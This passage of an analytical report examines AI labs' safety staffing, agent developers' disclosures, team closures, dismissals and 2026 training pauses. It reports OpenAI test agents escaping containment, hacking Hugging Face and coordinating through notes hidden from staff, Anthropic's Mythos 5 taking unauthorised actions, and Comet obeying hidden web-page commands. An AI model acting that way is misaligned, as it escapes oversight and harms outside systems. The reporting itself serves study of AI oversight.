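The restrictions covered more than commercial secrets. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' complaints that the company also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Both kinds of work can matter for safety. Safety researchers at DeepMind also told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

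Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and that the drop was particularly steep at DeepMind. They attribute this partly to secrecy and partly to DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Researchers who move to a product team may write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing.

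OpenAI became more secretive about capabilities earlier. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's limits on publishing have also affected policy research. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for highly advanced AI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons.

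These accounts show that a company can publish fewer papers because its rules changed, even if its research did not. They do not establish whether safety or capability research lost more papers, so they cannot be used to correct the published share. A random sample of all of a company's projects, including unpublished ones, would avoid this problem.

### What agent developers disclose

Companies that sell AI agents publish few research papers, so the best evidence about them comes from product documents. Staufer and colleagues checked 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that could use tools and do most of a task without help. Each agent also had to be popular or come from a developer that was prominent in the industry or worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers then looked up 45 facts about each agent,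 including eight about safety.

| Public information about the agent | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Documented tests by outsiders | 3 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its safety entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products.

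Many developers publish a general policy but no test results. Developers referred to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for half of the agents, three times as many as had published test results. Data security certificates were even more common. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, though the researchers note that Chinese developers may follow rules without publicly documenting that they do.

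Missing safety results are more telling when a developer has published benchmark scores for how well the same agent completes tasks, because that developer has the staff to run tests and is willing to publish the results. Staufer and colleagues found that such developers often gave no safety results. They call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes broad principles and withholds the evidence outsiders would need to judge the risk.

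The gaps can matter in practice. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, gives the user almost no chance to step in while it carries out a task. The researchers found no safety tests of Comet itself and no testing by outsiders. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could treat hidden text on a web page as commands, and that an attacker could use a link to extract data from services the user had connected. Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns.

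### What a missing document shows about staffing

A developer that publishes no safety tests may still employ people who run them. Perplexity's Comet browser had no safety report, but the company had published research on defending against hidden commands, so someone there was working on the problem. HubSpot paid for an outside security test but kept the results private.

Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. The distinction matters a lot for the 25 of 30 agents without published safety results, because developers may have tested some of them without publishing the results. The number of agents tested could be as low as 5, if developers published results for every agent they tested, or as high as 30, if they tested every agent but published few results.

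A late document can also be a poor guide to how a company staffs safety work. In 2024 Google promised, along with other companies, to "publicly report" what its models could do and how risky they were. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. Google DeepMind had a sizeable safety staff throughout those weeks, even though no published document showed safety work on the model. The delay is much better evidence of how Google treated its promise than of how it staffed safety work.

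The survey also covered information about each agent, not the model it runs on, so an agent built on an OpenAI model could have eight empty safety entries even though OpenAI had tested the model at length.

Publishing a safety report is better evidence of staffing than publishing none, because someone had to do the work it describes. For example, OpenAI could describe the results of testing ChatGPT Agent for fairness, weapons risks and hacking ability only because someone had run those tests. But even a long report does not show how many people did the work, whether they were employees or contractors, or whether they had time to repeat a test that went badly.

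Staufer and colleagues think voluntary reporting has failed and that governments may need to set requirements. Agent developers can currently say nothing about their safety tests, whether they have good ones or none. A rule that made them publish their tests, or state that they had not run any, would also make it easier to judge safety staffing.

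## What happens when an ethics or safety team stands in the way of a product

An ethics or safety team can have staff, compute and many publications and still lose every argument about a launch. How much authority it has becomes clear when it asks for something that would slow the company down, cost it money or damage its reputation. Since 2020, technology companies have closed several ethics and safety teams and dismissed some of their members. But companies sometimes act on safety concerns, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they paused training in 2026.

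Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and gives their work priority for a while. Executives then lose interest, commercial pressure grows and the team's funding shrinks. Some members complain in public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

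| Case | Size | Task | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 | About 12 | Research on bias and other social effects of AI | Removed both leaders but kept the team |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Helping designers apply the company's AI principles | Laid off the remaining members |
| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Unclear | Checking AI products for bias and similar problems | Moved the members to other teams |
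| OpenAI's superalignment team, 2024 | About 25 | Finding ways to control AI more intelligent than people | Merged the work into wider research |
| OpenAI's mission alignment team, 2026 | 7 | Promoting the company's mission to staff and the public | Moved the members to other jobs |
| Three OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | 3 | Included work on monitoring AI and with an outside evaluator | Dismissed them |

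These are the best-known cases, but only Microsoft's involved a public dispute over a particular product.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, which Google was starting to use in its search engine. The paper warned about the models' energy use, their biased training data, and text so fluent that readers might think the model understood it. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, though Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work.

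Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. She had used a program to search her old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

The team survived under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. In May 2021, she said Google would double its responsible AI research staff to 200. Judged by staff numbers alone, Google's commitment to ethics would have appeared to grow just after it had removed both of the team's leaders.

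According to the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, Microsoft's ethics and society team warned in 2022 that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could closely imitate living artists and threaten their income. The team suggested blocking artists' names from the descriptions. Employees said Microsoft began launching the tool without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

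By then, Microsoft had cut the team to about seven people. An executive told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, and that the ethics work would move into product teams. In March 2023, the company laid off the rest of the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

Microsoft's other figures support its claim that it was not abandoning the work. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. In May 2023 it said that almost 350 employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. A year later it said that over 400 did, more than half of them full time, so the full-time staff grew from roughly 120 to more than 200. However, Microsoft decided what counted as responsible AI work, and the totals don't show whether anyone took over the closed team's job of challenging designs before launch.

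Meta's decision to break up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 is less informative, because it is unclear whether a dispute over a product played any part. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would help it expand the work and that it would keep investing in responsible AI.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

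The superalignment team's dispute with OpenAI was about priorities, including the compute the company had promised the team. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time before reaching a "breaking point". Sutskever, however, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build highly advanced AI that was safe and beneficial.

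OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month OpenAI set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security decisions across all its projects.

Before then, safety researchers seem to have relied on individual executives to resolve disputes. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Murati left the company in September 2024. A team that depends on one executive's judgement can lose its influence when that person leaves, even if the team stays the same.

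Other safety staff left too. The Decoder, citing Vox, reported in May 2024 that at least seven people working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left since the previous November, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed over alleged leaks. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 such staff remained by late August. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

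Losing 14 of 30 people is far more than ordinary turnover would explain. If a fifth of a company's employees left in a normal year, a group of 30 would lose about four in eight months. But the count comes from Kokotajlo, a critic who had himself resigned, and it depends on whom he counted as working on the safety of highly advanced AI rather than of current products. He also said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some had good offers elsewhere, and when several respected colleagues leave, others may follow.

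Some of the team's research continued after the closure. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, so their departures were a bigger loss for OpenAI than for the field of AI safety.

OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team in February 2026 is a weaker example of conflict, since there was no public dispute and OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. By August he had left OpenAI, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

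### Dismissals that the two sides explain differently

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

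The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company had brought in METR to investigate a security incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

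The fired researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, on 8 October, a week after the dismissals were first reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They worried that the way the company talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Remaining staff could be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because they don't know exactly what they must avoid.

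Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company that shares secrets with outside evaluators needs to trust its staff to respect limits on what they share. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what their managers had allowed, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a capability researcher for sharing as much.

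In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to it.

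Such rules may especially affect safety researchers, because they work with outside evaluators, academics and their counterparts at rival companies, while an engineer who makes training faster has little reason to share anything. OpenAI could still lose more safety researchers than capability researchers even if it applied a rule equally to everyone.

In early 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also fired a top safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a summary by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but she could also have been fired for an unrelated reason.

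### Paused training and delayed launches

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

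OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Work on existing products continued.

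OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down Astra, a forthcoming model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Every earlier OpenAI model had been one level lower. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

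OpenAI halted any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and its framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating and described the safeguards needed for a release. The public was using Astra that autumn. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the planned release date had been unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the company delayed the release.

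*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company restricted its systems' internet access and built a tool that blocks attempts to escape from a test. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all.

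Olson's estimate implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170 safety staff in March. If the 150 engineers count as safety staff, Anthropic's total rose sharply within months. Otherwise, its safety headcount leaves out the company's largest known transfer of people to protective work.

Anthropic's public statements were less clear than its actions. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later it disclosed a pause in some training. Depending on when that pause began, it may already have been in effect when Anthropic made the first statement.

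Companies have also delayed launches without a public crisis. In July 2025 OpenAI put off the release of a model that anyone could download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* describes this as the second delay in four weeks. Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back. OpenAI released the model that August. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and a product executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual.

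### Who had the power to stop the work

These pauses show that safety concerns can stop expensive work at a frontier developer, but they are weaker evidence that a safety team can. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The company denies that it disbanded its preparedness team in July, but even if it did, it still applied the framework the team had worked on.

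A written threshold helped in Astra's case because the framework specified in advance what the company had to do. But in February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. It paused anyway that summer, so a formal promise was not necessary for a pause.

Both companies paused training after agents had attacked or interfered with outside systems. This suggests that managers respond more readily to actual harm than to warnings. OpenAI disputes part of this interpretation, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its tests of Astra also identified a danger before the model's release.

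It isn't known whether OpenAI's safety staff asked for wider monitoring before July. The company says it focused on the runs it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run that used tools. If staff asked and managers refused, the incident would be a serious example of a team having too little authority. If nobody asked, the staff failed to foresee the problem, and more authority would not have helped.

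The risk that safety researchers would leave may also have played a part. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, even more researchers would have left OpenAI. Some of the companies' leaders had also just signed the employees' open letter on slowing AI development.

OpenAI has since given some staff clearer power to stop work. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Unlike the ethics owner in the refund agent example, they don't have to prove that something is dangerous. But the rule covers training and testing rather than product launches, and safety staff share the decision with researchers who may want their run to continue.

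OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. If those runs took up 30 of a company's 100 units of research compute, monitoring would need another 6. Anthropic's narrow safety research used about 6 of every 100 units of its research compute in July. A single decision about safeguards can therefore commit as much compute as a safety team's entire research budget. Outside researchers who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 found gaps in it, and the company has since extended the monitoring.

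Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that companies needed predictable and verifiable rules instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Closures make news and quiet successes do not

Journalists are much more likely to hear about a team that lost an argument than one that won. Suppose safety and ethics teams raise 100 serious objections over five years, and managers accept 80 of them. If the public learns about 5 of the 20 rejected objections and 2 of the 80 accepted ones, someone judging from the public cases would conclude that managers reject about 70% of objections, when they actually reject 20%.

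The people who speak publicly are also a self-selected group. Someone who leaves because a company ignored their warnings has more reason to talk to a reporter than a colleague who stayed after getting a product changed. Leike and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI unhappy with its priorities, and their accounts alone can't show how typical their experience was.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep complaints out of the news. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a public letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer noted that the group made few specific allegations and suggested that the agreements might explain why. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms.

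Companies also publicise some successes. OpenAI told Axios about the Astra delay before announcing it, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and critics were asking how its agents had escaped. Large acts of caution may therefore be easier to find than small ones, such as a product team dropping a feature after one conversation with an ethics owner.

We cannot estimate from the known cases how often safety and ethics teams win. The cases do show that a company can overrule such a team, remove its leaders or break it up without having to justify the decision to anyone outside, and that a company can pause work worth a great deal of money. To estimate how often each happens, companies would have to record every request for a delay or change, who made it and what the managers decided. They could publish yearly totals without revealing product secrets.

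### How to tell integration from a cut

If a company closes an ethics or safety team and says it has integrated the work, the same people should still be doing that work a year later, with at least the same budget and the same right to object to a launch. If most of them have left or taken up other duties, or can object only through the manager in charge of the launch, the company has cut back its ethics or safety work.

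OpenAI's superalignment team had poor staff retention. Its leaders had left by the time the company closed it, and three months later, by Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the wider group of safety researchers had left too. At Microsoft, the seven people in the closed team lost their jobs, but the number of people working on responsible AI across the company grew. At Google, there were plans to expand the wider research group, but the people who had led the dispute with management were gone.

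It is too early to judge the changes OpenAI made in 2026. It closed its mission alignment team in February, less than a year ago, but the team's head has already left. Dylan Scandinaro led the preparedness team for about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI says the people who lead work on the preparedness team's subjects all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety.

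None of the companies has published enough about these teams to answer the questions about budget and the right to object. The right to object matters most for a team whose main job is to challenge products. A research team might keep all its people and compute after a reorganisation but no longer have anyone who can take a concern to the chief executive.

A fair test would also compare safety teams with other teams in the same company. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, in 2026, and Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left that year. If product teams lose as many people and change managers as often as safety teams do, instability is a general problem at the company. It may still damage safety work more, because safety teams have no revenue to point to when the company reorganises.

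The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI itself announces the next pause when another model reaches a critical threshold. If it does, its new arrangement is working at least as well as it did in August. If an outsider has to discover the problem instead, the company may have lost something when it changed the team.

### What safety teams had achieved by 2026

A safety team could win every dispute and still do little to reduce danger if its methods were poor. One way to judge its work is to ask why the company's models have not caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them do harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat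 likely" that the company could prevent or limit a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

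Why a model's risk is low matters because capabilities keep growing. In a hypothetical example, company A's model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and A's safeguards prevent 99 of every 100 such catastrophes. Company B's much weaker model has a 0.01% chance, and B has no working safeguards. Both companies now face a risk of 0.01%. If each then builds a model with a 10% risk before safeguards and keeps the same safeguards, A's risk rises to 0.1% and B's to 10%.

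METR's judgement puts Anthropic closer to B than the size and reputation of its safety teams might suggest. But Anthropic's staff ran many of the tests that show what the models can do, and without such tests nobody could be confident that the models' capabilities were limited. This part of the review covered misalignment, not the safeguards that stop people from using the models to make weapons. Safety work can also prevent harms other than an earlier catastrophe.

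Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, again agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic will soon be less able to rely on its models being too limited to cause a catastrophe, and will have to rely more on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found less convincing.
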